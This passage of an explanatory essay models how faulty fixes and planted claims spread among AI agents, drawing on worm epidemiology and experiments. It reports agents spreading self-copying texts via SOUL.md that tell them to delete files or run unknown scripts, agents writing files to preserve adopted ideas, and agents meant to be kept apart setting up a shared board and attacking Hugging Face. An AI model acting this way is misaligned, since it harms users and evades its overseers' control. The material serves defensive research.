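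Even in those cases, Rosenstock and colleagues recommend trying other remedies before cutting communication. A group can have some members keep testing the less popular option, or it can require a minimum amount of data before anyone accepts or rejects a solution. In a knowledge store, the first remedy would mean having some agents solve a problem without looking up the answer, which would repeat some of the work the store exists to save. Rosenstock and colleagues also discuss a related model in which members sometimes try the option that currently looks worse. The ring performed better when members did so 5% of the time, and the complete network performed better when they did so 35% of the time. They also cite a model in which some members push their own view regardless of the evidence, as someone planting instructions would. The better-connected groups did better in that model too.

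All these models assume that each trial is a fair sample of how well an option performs, so misleading results are bad luck and enough data will outweigh them. Testing the payment retry with a simulated provider violates that assumption, because no real customer can ever pay twice in the simulation. Even if ten thousand agents published every detail of every run, they would only become more certain that the retry works. To correct the error, someone needs a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison of the shop's orders with the provider's record of charges. Wide sharing then becomes an advantage, because the correction can reach every agent that would otherwise have copied the retry.

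## When does copying outrun correction?

A correction can reach every agent that an error reached, but it starts spreading later. Before anyone can withdraw the payment retry, a customer has to complain about a second charge, and someone at the shop has to trace it to the code and decide what to do. The *response time* runs from the first harmful use of a solution to its effective withdrawal, including the time people take to notice, decide and undo. Other agents can keep copying the retry during that time.

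These examples show how quickly the number of users might grow among 10,000 hypothetical deployments that could all use the retry. The rates are illustrative, not measured.

### Three patterns of growth

Suppose agents search a store only when they hit a problem, and payment timeouts lead 30 deployments an hour to find and adopt the retry, regardless of how many already use it. The number of deployments using it grows roughly linearly, to 120 after 4 hours and 240 after 8. If people take twice as long to respond, about twice as many deployments will be using the retry.

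Growth is exponential when each copy leads to further copies. An agent that receives the retry in a message may recommend it in its own messages, or write it into the AGENTS.md file of a shared project. The *doubling time* is how long the number of users takes to double early in the spread. With a doubling time of 30 minutes, one user becomes 16 after 2 hours, fewer than the 60 the store would have produced. But after 4 hours there are about 250, compared with 120 from the store. With exponential growth, taking twice as long to respond squares the number of users, at least until few deployments are left to adopt the retry.

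A store can also produce exponential growth if popular entries rank higher. In cq, confirmations from adopters move an entry up the search results, where more agents find it and may confirm it too. Once the entry ranks first, it can't rise any further and gains users only as fast as agents run into the problem and search for it, so growth becomes linear again.

Errors can also spread without any agent recommending a solution to another, when deployments synchronise automatically. If every deployment downloads the latest version of a shared skill file once an hour, a faulty payment skill reaches all 10,000 deployments within the hour, and about half of them within 30 minutes if the downloads are evenly spaced. A deployment that handles no payments could hold the file for months without using it, but people have very little time to stop the file from being copied.

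Real channels resemble all three patterns. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, distinguishes registries that agents pull skills from, systems that push skills to users, and hybrids in which each user can override the shared version. When agents pull skills, the number of copies should usually grow linearly, unless the registry ranks skills by popularity. When skills are pushed, the number should jump in a single step if one publisher supplies everyone, and grow exponentially if recipients send on what they receive.

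Counts of published skills are a poor guide to these rates. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well skills work, counted about 2 million of them, up from 37,000 in January 2026, with a peak of 33,692 new ones on 7 April. Many of those skills may have no users, and the count gives no doubling time for any one of them.

### Growth against withdrawal

Deployments also stop using solutions, because an agent finds the fault or a developer rewrites the code. Let *b* be the adoption rate, meaning the number of further deployments that each user leads to adopt per hour while nearly all the others have yet to do so. Let *g* be the withdrawal rate, at which users drop the solution. Early in the spread, the number of users *n* changes at the rate

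dn/dt = (b − g)n.

The number of users grows at first only if *b* exceeds *g*. The doubling time is then about 0.69/*r*, where *r* = *b* − *g*. If *b* is 1 per hour and *g* is 0.5, the number of users doubles about every 83 minutes. If agents become better at spotting the fault and *g* rises to 1.5, the number halves about every 83 minutes instead.

The ratio *b*/*g* is the average number of further adoptions that one user causes before dropping the solution, and the number of users grows when this ratio exceeds 1. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this epidemic threshold to harmful behaviour passing between agents, and *From Spark to Fire* (2026) applies a related threshold to a single false claim. In the simplest version of Wu and colleagues' model, the ratio is the number of other agents that an affected agent reaches, multiplied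 by the probability that each goes along with what it receives.

Suppose an agent passes the retry to ten others before dropping it, and one recipient in 20 adopts it. The ratio is 0.5, and the whole chain averages two deployments, counting the first. If one recipient in five adopts it, the ratio is 2, and the chain may grow until there are no deployments left to reach. Wu and colleagues did not observe a self-sustaining chain of this kind, and they write that estimating the contact and recovery rates would take experiments on instrumented groups of agents.

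Even above the threshold, an error can die out by luck. If the rates are constant, a chain that begins with one user dies out early with probability *g*/*b*, which is one half when *b* is twice *g*. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, ran 500 simulations per setting of a false claim among 32 agents that could reject or correct it. They counted an outbreak when at least seven agents had passed the claim on as true. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at a ratio of 0.64 and in 19.6% at 1.20. Even at 2.4, about 42% of runs never became outbreaks. One harmless release of a bad solution is therefore weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

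Niu and colleagues also found that whether denser connections between agents help an error spread depends on how the agents communicate. If an agent sends its claim to every neighbour, adding neighbours increases the number of exposures and raises the ratio. If it divides a fixed amount of communication among them, each link becomes weaker and the ratio stays the same.

Now suppose no deployment ever drops the retry. Growth still slows eventually, because more and more of an adopter's contacts are already users. The number of users after time *t*, starting from one among *N* deployments, follows the logistic curve

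n(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−rt)).

With a doubling time of 30 minutes, unchecked doubling would give 256 users after 4 hours, and the curve gives about 250. After 8 hours, unchecked doubling would give 65,536 users, more than six times the number of deployments, while the curve gives about 8,700.

| How the retry spreads | Users after 4 hours | After 8 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, 30 adoptions an hour | 120 | 240 | 720 |
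| Copying, doubling every 2 hours | 4 | 16 | 2,900 |
| Copying, doubling every 30 minutes | 250 | 8,700 | 10,000 |
| Hourly synchronisation | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose people want to withdraw the retry everywhere before it reaches 100 deployments, or 1% of the total. They have about 3 hours and 20 minutes from the first adoption if the number of adoptions doubles every 30 minutes, and about 13 hours if it doubles every 2 hours. A team that needs a working day to respond would meet the 13-hour deadline but badly miss the shorter one. Some of that time will pass before the team starts responding, because the first double charge comes after the first adoption, and the first complaint comes later still.

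If deployments must find the fault separately, the deadline applies to each of them. If use of the retry doubles every 30 minutes when nobody drops it, *b* is about 1.39 per hour, so the spread reverses only if the average user drops the retry within 43 minutes. For a 2-hour doubling time, the limit is just under 3 hours.

When growth is linear, separate withdrawals limit the number of users but don't bring it to zero. If 30 deployments an hour adopt the retry and each keeps it for 10 hours, the number of users settles at about 300 and stays there as long as agents can still find the entry. Deleting the entry stops new adoptions. If skills synchronise automatically, a developer who deletes the faulty skill from one machine may get it back at the next download, until someone corrects the shared source.

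### What computer worms did

Researchers have measured how fast computer worms spread. A worm is a program that breaks into a machine through a software fault and uses that machine to attack others, without anyone opening a file. Code Red exploited a fault in Microsoft's web server, for which Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June 2001. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy tracked the worm by recording connections to blocks of internet addresses, including many where no machine existed. On 19 July they counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. The count grew exponentially for more than five hours and fitted a logistic curve reasonably well.

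A version released a week earlier had spread slowly. Every machine it infected attacked the same list of addresses in the same order, so new copies mostly tried machines that earlier copies had already reached. In the 19 July version, each copy generated its own random list. Similarly, agents that pass a fix around one small team may exchange many messages about it, but the fix can spread exponentially across deployments only if new copies reach agents that haven't seen it.

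Code Red spread much faster than people fixed the machines it could infect. Rebooting a machine removed the worm but not the fault it exploited, and many machines were infected while their owners were still installing the patch. In late July the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage. The patched share climbed from 32% to 64% only after the worm began spreading again on 1 August.

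Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) put its doubling time at 8.5 seconds. Their later article, *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), gives 37 minutes for Code Red. Code Red had to open a connection and wait for each target to answer, whereas Slammer fitted into a single packet that an infected machine could send without waiting. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Many network operators responded quickly and began blocking it within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could.

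In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red among 360,000 vulnerable machines to estimate how quickly a defence would have had to act. They counted a defence as fully effective if, with 95% certainty, it kept infections to 1% of those machines after 24 hours. Defenders who blocked infected machines one by one had to block each within 20 minutes of its infection. This is the threshold from the timing model. An infected machine made 10 attempts a second and needed about 20 minutes on average to find another vulnerable one, so a machine blocked sooner would infect fewer than one other on average. Defenders who could recognise the worm's content and block every copy at once had 2 hours. Against a worm making 1,000 attempts a second, even that method had to work within about 2 minutes.

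For agents, removing an entry from a central store resembles blocking the content everywhere, while asking each developer to find and delete the code resembles blocking machines one by one. Central removal allows more time to respond, but only where it covers nearly all the routes. When filters on 75% of customer networks took 2 hours to react, the simulated worm still reached over a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 100 largest internet providers covered almost every path, yet a worm making 100 attempts a second still reached 18% of the machines through the few unblocked paths, however fast the filters reacted. Copies of the retry in repositories and agents' memories could similarly let it keep spreading after someone deletes the original entry.

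Moore and colleagues also warn against planning for the average outbreak. After 4 hours without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but at least 80% in the worst 5% of outbreaks. Some outbreaks got ahead because the worm happened to find a few vulnerable machines early, and they stayed ahead. The researchers add that limiting how often each machine may contact new ones would slow a worm but leave its growth exponential.

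### Where the comparison with worms fails

In those simulations, the worm infected every vulnerable machine it contacted, but an agent that reads about the payment retry may reject it. The adoption rate therefore depends on agents' judgement as well as their contacts. The rate may also change as more agents adopt the fix. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, agents were more likely to support an opinion when more of the others did. If agents treat fixes in the same way, an error could fade while few agents use it but take over once many do.

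Differences between agents can stop a spread that begins above the threshold. Niu and colleagues placed six instances of xAI's grok-4.3 in small networks and planted one false claim in each of 36 invented tasks. Each of the other agents had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and saw reports from its neighbours with a stated reliability of 80%. On average, a third of the first sender's neighbours adopted the claim, so the sender converted 0.67 agents when it had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five.

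By the threshold rule, the claim should have kept spreading in the two denser networks, but in the 12 tasks that the researchers ran to the end, it reached only a third of the other agents in each. The model followed the stated reliabilities exactly in all 420 decisions, so only agents whose private source was less than 80% reliable adopted the claim. Once all of those agents had adopted it, the spread stopped. The one-third adoption rate follows from the numbers the researchers chose, so it is little guide to how often agents would accept a real fix. Still, the experiment shows that extrapolating from the first few adoptions can overestimate how far an error will spread.

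Solutions also apply only to some deployments. If only 600 of the 10,000 deployments handle payments, the retry can't spread to 8,700 shops, however fast agents copy it. If 400 of those 600 already attach an idempotency key to every payment, they would be counted as users and might confirm the entry, but only the other 200 could charge a customer twice.

Agents' errors are also harder to contain because agents rarely copy a fix word for word. They adapt it to the project, changing names and structure, so a search for the original text may miss it. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changed its form with every infection, blocking it by content would work no better than blocking infected machines one by one. In their simulation, blocking by content left 2 hours to respond, while blocking machines one by one left 20 minutes.

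Finally, most copying between agents is useful, unlike the spread of a worm. Slammer could be blocked with little disruption because it used a network port that few other programs needed. According to *Slammer Worm Dissection*, if a worm had used the port that carries ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. Similarly, halting all new entries to a knowledge store would also hold back correct fixes, including the correction to the error being copied.

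Niu and colleagues calculate that agents can need more neighbours to correct errors than they can have without errors spreading. In their illustration, 32 agents each have a 65% chance of being right and check their answers by majority vote with their neighbours. Each needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. Suppose each neighbour an agent sends a claim to adds a fixed amount of exposure. If a third of exposed agents adopt a false claim, an evenly connected network stays below the threshold for spread as long as each agent has fewer than 25 neighbours, so having 16 to 24 meets both requirements. If two-thirds adopt it, no network meets both. The calculation treats the agents' answers as independent, so it probably overstates how much the extra neighbours improve accuracy.

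### Why the number of users is not the harm

Slammer probably infected fewer machines than Code Red and carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and trouble with data entry at an emergency call centre. The worst Code Red did directly to an infected machine was deface a web page, but Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that recovering from it and its successors cost more than $2.6 billion. The harm from either worm could not have been predicted from the number of machines it infected.

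The harm from a copied solution depends on how often each deployment uses it, how often a use goes wrong, how much damage each failure does and how much of that damage people can reverse. How long each deployment uses the solution therefore matters as well as the number of deployments. In the example with a 30-minute doubling time, users accumulate a total of about 180 hours of use in the first 4 hours and about 14,600 in the first 8. If each shop charges one customer twice for every 50 hours of use, there are about 4 double charges after 4 hours and 290 after 8. Between hours 4 and 8, the number of users grows 35-fold, but the total number of double charges grows about 80-fold.

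With hourly synchronisation, the retry has 10,000 users after 8 hours instead of 8,700, only 15% more. But most of them have had it since the first hour, and together they have used it for about 75,000 hours, assuming that every shop starts using it as soon as it arrives. At the same failure rate, that causes 1,500 double charges, five times as many.

It also means that a response can be worth making even when it comes too late to limit the spread. The filters that operators set up against Slammer prevented almost no infections, but they cut the traffic that was overloading networks. Withdrawing the retry after every shop has adopted it would still prevent any further double charges.

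The harm from each use may depend on how many deployments share the solution. One shop that resends its requests after a timeout adds almost nothing to a payment provider's load. If thousands do so while the provider is already struggling, the extra requests could make a slow service unavailable, even for shops that attach a key to every payment. Testing a single deployment would not reveal this problem.

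Reversibility can matter more than all the other factors. If the 290 double charges average $40, customers are temporarily out of pocket by $11,600, and the shops can refund nearly all of it once they know. By contrast, suppose another shared fix frees disk space by deleting old files, and in five deployments those files include the only copy of the order history. Five users are far too few to trigger any alarm based on popularity, and deleting the fix from the shared store would not recover the lost orders.

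## What do experiments show about errors spreading among agents?

The adoption rates in those examples were invented, and the outcomes depended heavily on them. Experiments give some idea of how often one agent accepts what another passes on. Their results range from teams in which every agent accepted a false claim to chains in which false statements became rarer with each handover. Much of the difference comes from how the error was introduced, what accepting it required agents to do, and what the researchers counted as adoption.

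### A false claim in a small team

*From Spark to Fire* contains both a mathematical model of how a false claim moves through a team and tests of the claim's progress in real agent software. In the model, time passes in rounds, and each agent reads the latest output of certain colleagues. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. Let *p* be the probability that one colleague relying on the claim leads the agent to do the same, and *d* the probability that an agent drops it. Then

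sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − d) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − p sⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over the colleagues *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The first term covers an agent that keeps the claim, and the second covers one that newly adopts it.

Suppose *p* is 0.37 and the claim is that a shop can safely resend any payment that times out. An agent that sees one colleague rely on the claim has a 37% chance of adopting it. If it sees three colleagues do so, the chance rises to 75%, because the chance of resisting all three is 0.63³, or 25%. In the model, each colleague has an independent chance of persuading the agent, even if all three took the claim from the same note.

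When few agents rely on the claim, their number grows if *pρ* is greater than *d*. Here *ρ*, the spectral radius of the network, measures how much the connections between agents let a claim multiply. For five agents, *ρ* is 4 if every agent reads every other, and 2 if four workers exchange messages only with a manager. In a one-way chain *ρ* is 0, so the rule predicts no growth, yet a claim can still travel from the first agent to the last. The researchers call the rule a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

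To fit the model, they planted a random codeword in teams of five agents and ran each arrangement 20 times, with five rounds per run. They counted an agent as affected if its output contained the exact codeword. The best-fitting *p* was 0.92 in the chain, 0.67 in the team with a manager and 0.37 where everyone read everyone, and *d* was close to zero in every arrangement. But an agent can't check whether a meaningless codeword is correct and has no reason to object to it, so these values are weak evidence of how often agents would drop a faulty fix.

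The researchers then tested a meaningful claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the standing instructions of the agent that started the work, in teams of three or four agents built with six common frameworks. An agent counted as adopting the claim if it passed it on or relied on it, but not if it rejected it. In five frameworks every agent adopted the claim, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89% did on average. Several teams included a reviewer, but the claim still spread.

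In teams with a central agent, how far the claim spread depended heavily on where it started. In LangGraph, it reached every agent when it started with the supervisor, but the infection rate was 9.7% when it started with a worker. In CrewAI, the corresponding rates were 100% and 15.9%.

Agents have good reason to follow standing instructions, which are close to orders. In a separate test, the researchers put an error in one ordinary message and checked whether it reached the team's finished work. They ran each combination of framework, type of task and wording 60 times. A plainly stated error usually didn't reach the finished work. It did in at most 3% of runs in CrewAI, and the highest rate in any framework was 47%, in MetaGPT on mathematical problems. When the message presented the error as company policy or an urgent security fix, the error reached the finished work in 77% to 100% of runs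 in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

This contrast matters for how agents share solutions, because an agent treats a skill file as instructions, much like the notice in the first test, while an entry in a knowledge store is more like a message. An honest agent can also make an error persuasive without intending to. For example, it might truthfully write "this retry fixed the timeout and all the tests pass", which gives the reader a reason to accept the fix. The experiment did not test whether such a statement persuades agents as well as an appeal to company policy does.

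The researchers also corrected the error at different points in the workflow. On average, 1.0 rounds were affected before a correction at the second step, and 3.9 before one at the sixth. They interpret this increase as growing resistance to correction. But because they counted erroneous work produced before the correction, the total would rise with delay even if the agents accepted every correction immediately. They also don't name the language model that the agents ran on, so it is hard to judge whether current models would behave the same way.

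### Checking each message before delivery

The same researchers built software that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into the smallest claims that can be verified separately, then compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the software returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence, to be rewritten. After a set number of failed rewrites, it removes the contradictory claim and sends the rest.

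Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it, and the software has three modes for handling them. In Speed mode, it labels them as uncertain and forwards them. In Balanced mode, it looks up only those from influential agents, such as one that summarises everyone's work. In Strict mode, it looks up all of them. For these lookups, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and a knowledge base they had built themselves.

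They tested the software on three of the frameworks with the same kinds of messages as before. They compared it with agents that reviewed their own messages, with a guardrail that judged whole messages, and with a guard that controlled which agent could act next.

| Method | Runs with no planted error in the finished work | Runs that also produced usable work | Tokens per usable, error-free run | Seconds per usable, error-free run |
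|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Claim checking, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Claim checking, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Claim checking, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| Whole-message guardrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Control over which agent acts | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

In a related test without any protection, only about 2% of runs kept the error out, and each run took about 41 seconds and used about 7,400 tokens. The comparison is rough because the sets of runs differed, but even Speed mode seems to more than triple the running time. Strict mode uses nearly three times as many tokens as Speed mode and prevents only a few more failures. The whole-message guardrail kept most errors out, but it usually left the team without a usable result.

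Blocking false claims was essential. When the software could identify them but not hold them back, only 3% of runs escaped the error, hardly more than with no protection. That version still used about 35,000 tokens a run, so the checking added computation with almost no benefit.

The software was less reliable in LangGraph, where even Strict mode stopped only 77% of the errors presented as urgent security fixes. It also needs something to check a claim against. In the payment case, the knowledge base would need an entry on double charging, and the software would have to connect that entry to the retry. If the message states only that resending the request made the test pass, the claim is true, so the software would probably let it through.

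### Do errors grow or fade along a chain?

Agents that revise one another's work may remove errors without any special software. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked factual errors through 500 chains of agents answering questions in ten fields. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

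The researchers scored the 1,250 answers by splitting them into separate claims, comparing each claim with verified reference facts and combining the result with a language model's judgement. A score of 0 meant full support, and higher scores meant more unsupported or false content. In chains of three agents, the average score fell 36%, from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, so errors decreased along the chain by this measure.

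Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. They describe this as a trade-off between suppressing false content and preserving true content. Both measures could fall if later agents cut or softened doubtful claims and lost some correct ones in the process.

That tradeoff could be harmful when agents share a fix. Suppose an agent shortens "resend payments that time out, but only with an idempotency key" to "resend payments that time out". The agent has dropped the essential condition, but the new sentence is still close to the correct one, so a score based partly on similarity to reference facts may hardly change.

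*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which information was lost as a language model repeatedly rewrote news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the researchers tested whether a model could still answer factual questions about the original article. Nearly all the answers were correct at first, but fewer than two-thirds were by the eighth rewrite.

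The two results are compatible because the agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains could see the original question and may have already known the answer, whereas a model rewriting a news story for the eighth time has little besides the previous version to work from. An agent that copies a fix from a store without reading the payment provider's documentation is in much the same position as the model rewriting the story. If it reads the documentation, it may restore a condition that an earlier agent dropped.

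Jamshidi and colleagues' figures also don't show whether agents copied an error from one another or made it separately because of a common cause. Tracking an arbitrary codeword would reveal copying, since agents would be unlikely to come up with the same one separately, but they would have no reason to correct it as they would an error.

### What the seventeenfold figure measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents working independently "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for agents that debate as equals and 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. The researchers, mainly at Google, compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including software repair, financial analysis and web research.

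Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the tokens in the agents' work logs to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, so they do not mean that a team makes 17 times as many mistakes. They also report a simpler measure, the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 46.6%, so their failure rates were 63.0% and 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18.

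The independent agents also did not copy from one another, because they exchanged no messages. The system joined their answers together without comparing them, so one agent's mistake could end up in the final answer but could not change what another agent did. The 17.2 figure is therefore not an estimate of how far a wrong fix would spread through a shared store.

Kim and colleagues' measure of error amplification did not significantly predict success once they accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency and overhead. The effect of a coordinator also depended heavily on the task. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, but 50% worse on a planning task set in the game Minecraft and 19% worse on work in a command-line terminal. A coordinator can catch errors, but coordination takes effort that a single agent would put into the task.

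### Learning from faulty records

An agent can also copy errors from its own past. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested three agents on three different tasks and found that they tended to follow the experience stored in their memory, including the faulty parts. When the researchers added records selectively and deleted poor ones, performance was an average of 10 percentage points higher than with simpler policies.

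However, deleting a faulty rule may not be enough. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle they call error reproduction. For example, an agent might store the rule "resend payments that time out" and follow it in its next three jobs. Each job leaves a log showing that the agent resent a payment and the test passed. A developer finds the rule and deletes it, but the agent writes it again the next time it looks through its logs for lessons. Searching for copies of the old rule would not have prevented this, because the agent derived the new one from its logs.

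Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of memory using three open models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science exercises. After ten rounds of learning, they tested the agents on new tasks. In seven of nine comparisons, an agent that stored raw records of its work did better than one that stored rules drawn from those records. The researchers' own design keeps the raw records, writes advice for the current task and then discards it. This design beat the other memory designs in eight of the nine comparisons.

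With the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, for example, an agent without stored experience succeeded on 27.2% of the science exercises. Storing rules raised this to 34.0%, raw records to 43.8% and temporary advice to 52.6%. On average across the nine comparisons, stored rules also helped less than raw records but were better than nothing. However, some methods of extracting lessons can make an agent much less successful. ExpeL, an earlier method for learning general lessons from past attempts, reduced Llama 4 Scout's success on the household tasks from 29.3% to 7.2%, even though it raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4% to 88.0%.

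The evidence that errors reproduce is weaker than the evidence about performance. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules, which the cycle would produce, but the same model could also draw the same wrong lesson twice without relying on its earlier rule. Each agent also learned only from its own work. The experiments did not test whether, if agents wrote to a shared store, logs from one deployment could lead agents in others to write the faulty rule.

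### Ideas that carry instructions to spread

The best evidence that spread is often weak comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The researchers tried to design ideas that agents would pass on as much as possible. They had a language model, Kimi K2.5, write candidate texts, tested how well each one spread, and asked the model to improve the most successful. The results should therefore overstate how easily an ordinary idea would spread by accident.

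In one set of tests, six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns each. One agent started with an idea in its instructions and could only send messages to the others. The researchers tried two mostly benign ideas, the welfare of whales and of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the supremacy of AI over people and the dominance of one country. A language model read each agent's memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. The researchers counted an idea as adopted only if the file scored 3, which meant it clearly advocated the idea.

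Benign ideas spread among agents on most of the models, while harmful ones generally spread less. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B adopted the harmful idea of AI supremacy, but those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Even agents that adopted a harmful idea seldom acted on it in the most dangerous ways. An agent sent a command to the cloud system that hosted it in only one of 20 trials with Gemini 3 Flash, though agents more often wrote files to preserve the idea.

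Ideas also spread less when they had to pass through an intermediary. In one arrangement, the first agent could reach only one colleague, which could reach the rest. The idea often stopped there because the colleague convinced no one else. Much of the apparent spread in the fully connected team had therefore come from one persistent sender. By the measure used in the previous section, that sender might convert several agents, while those agents each converted fewer than one other on average.

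### A longer chain

To test spread over longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues paired agents, let them talk for up to ten turns each, then erased the conversation, so an idea could survive only in the agents' files. Each agent could edit a file named SOUL.md, which the system loaded into its instructions at the start of every session. The researchers then paired the agents that had taken up the idea with new ones, and repeated this for up to ten steps.

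Some texts survived to the end, but their ideas often changed. One message started as a call for loyalty to America's technological ecosystem and became advice about depending on Linux. The texts that survived best included an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word.

The researchers also designed texts with instructions to take an action, such as adding an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, deleting a user's files or running an installation script from an unknown source. Agents that had saved such a text in SOUL.md, which they load automatically, passed it on in 55% of meetings. At that rate, an agent that met two others would pass the text to 1.1 of them on average, just enough for the number of agents carrying it to grow. Agents that had saved it in another file, which they had to look up, succeeded only 17% of the time. When they failed, it was usually because they never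 tried to pass it on.

Susceptibility varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. Even when the researchers put the text in its own SOUL.md, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer and more capable models tended to resist, but capability alone did not reliably predict resistance.

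A short warning reduced adoption more than any other change. When the researchers added a paragraph to SOUL.md about patterns of thought that promote their own spread, adoption fell almost to zero. It stayed low even when they evolved new texts specifically to overcome the warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the other agent to delete the text, so the correction went back through the same channel as the error.

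Ordinary circumstances also gave some protection. Agents with their own task often focused on it and failed to pass the text on, and agents that believed they were on a social network trusted strangers less. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook, the social network for agents, they failed to produce a text that spread through posts alone. They had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash only when the text persuaded an agent to run a script that overwrote its SOUL.md directly. They also searched real activity on Moltbook and found several attempts to spread such texts, but no evidence that any had been very successful. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

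### Why a technical fix may behave differently

Claude Haiku 4.5 did not spread any of the harmful ideologies, but it did spread a text that led to the deletion of a user's files. That text described the files as rubbish left by a previous user of a shared machine and the deletion as routine cleaning. Haiku's resistance apparently depended more on how harmful a text looked than on the harm it would cause. However, the researchers never found a text that made Haiku steal and pass on secret credentials.

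A faulty payment retry looks even less suspicious than the cleaning instructions. It has no political aim and contains no instruction to abandon work. It also lacks the instruction to copy it that Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised as the mark of a computer worm. An agent passes the retry on because its developer has installed a tool for sharing useful solutions. A warning about ideas that promote their own spread would probably not lead an agent to question it.

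Coding work would also have a different effect. It distracted agents from spreading a cryptocurrency advertisement, but it is the reason an agent looks for a payment fix. The agent can then run the fix and see the test pass, but it could not have tested the case for AI supremacy.

Other differences should make the fix spread less. Only an agent with a payment problem can use it, and an agent that has solved the problem has no particular reason to tell others, whereas the first agent in the coding team did nothing but send messages. A fix is also easier to refute than an ideology, because one record of a double charge is enough to show that it is faulty. Agents may therefore accept a faulty fix more readily once they see it, but they may see it less often and abandon it faster when good evidence appears.

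No experiment described here directly compared how readily agents act on plausible but faulty fixes and on overtly harmful instructions. A fair comparison would give the same models a faulty fix of this kind, a correct fix and an overtly harmful instruction through the same channel, and measure how often agents acted on each. It would also repeat the test with a warning that fits the problem, such as an instruction to check the conditions under which a fix was tested. The success of the warning in *Mind Viruses* is encouraging, but agents were told exactly what to look for. A warning against every solution that might be wrong would be much harder to follow and could lead agents to reject good ones.

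### What the experiments have not measured

In most of these experiments, a few agents work on one job, often with the same model, tools and instructions. Independent deployments differ in all these respects, and most of their agents never exchange a message. The chain in *Mind Viruses* comes closest to this, because its agents work on separate machines and keep only their files between meetings. But the researchers decided who met whom, so the chain can't show how often agents with real work to do would meet.

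The researchers also counted rounds, turns and meetings rather than hours, so their results don't show how quickly errors spread in real time. Suppose each agent that carries an error passes it on in 55% of meetings and never drops it. The experiment would measure the same 55% however often agents met, but the number of carriers would double in about 75 minutes with one meeting an hour and in about nine days with one a week.

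None of the experiments included a person who noticed the harm, decided what to do and tried to undo it while agents kept copying. Corrections came from other agents, checking software or the researchers, who stepped in at a point they had chosen in advance. Whoever judged the results could also see the harm at the end of a run, without waiting for a complaint.

An experiment could fill much of this gap without putting real customers at risk. Researchers could put the faulty retry in a solution store shared by a few hundred simulated shops, and keep a similar group without access for comparison. The simulated bank would report double charges only after a delay, and the complaints would go to an engineer who didn't know about the retry. Researchers could then use timestamps to count how many shops adopted the retry before the engineer withdrew it.

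## What has happened when agents shared solutions in real systems?

The most detailed record of agents sharing solutions outside a planned experiment comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents that it had meant to keep apart, but they set up a shared message board. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account based on the board's messages and the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

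### How the board grew

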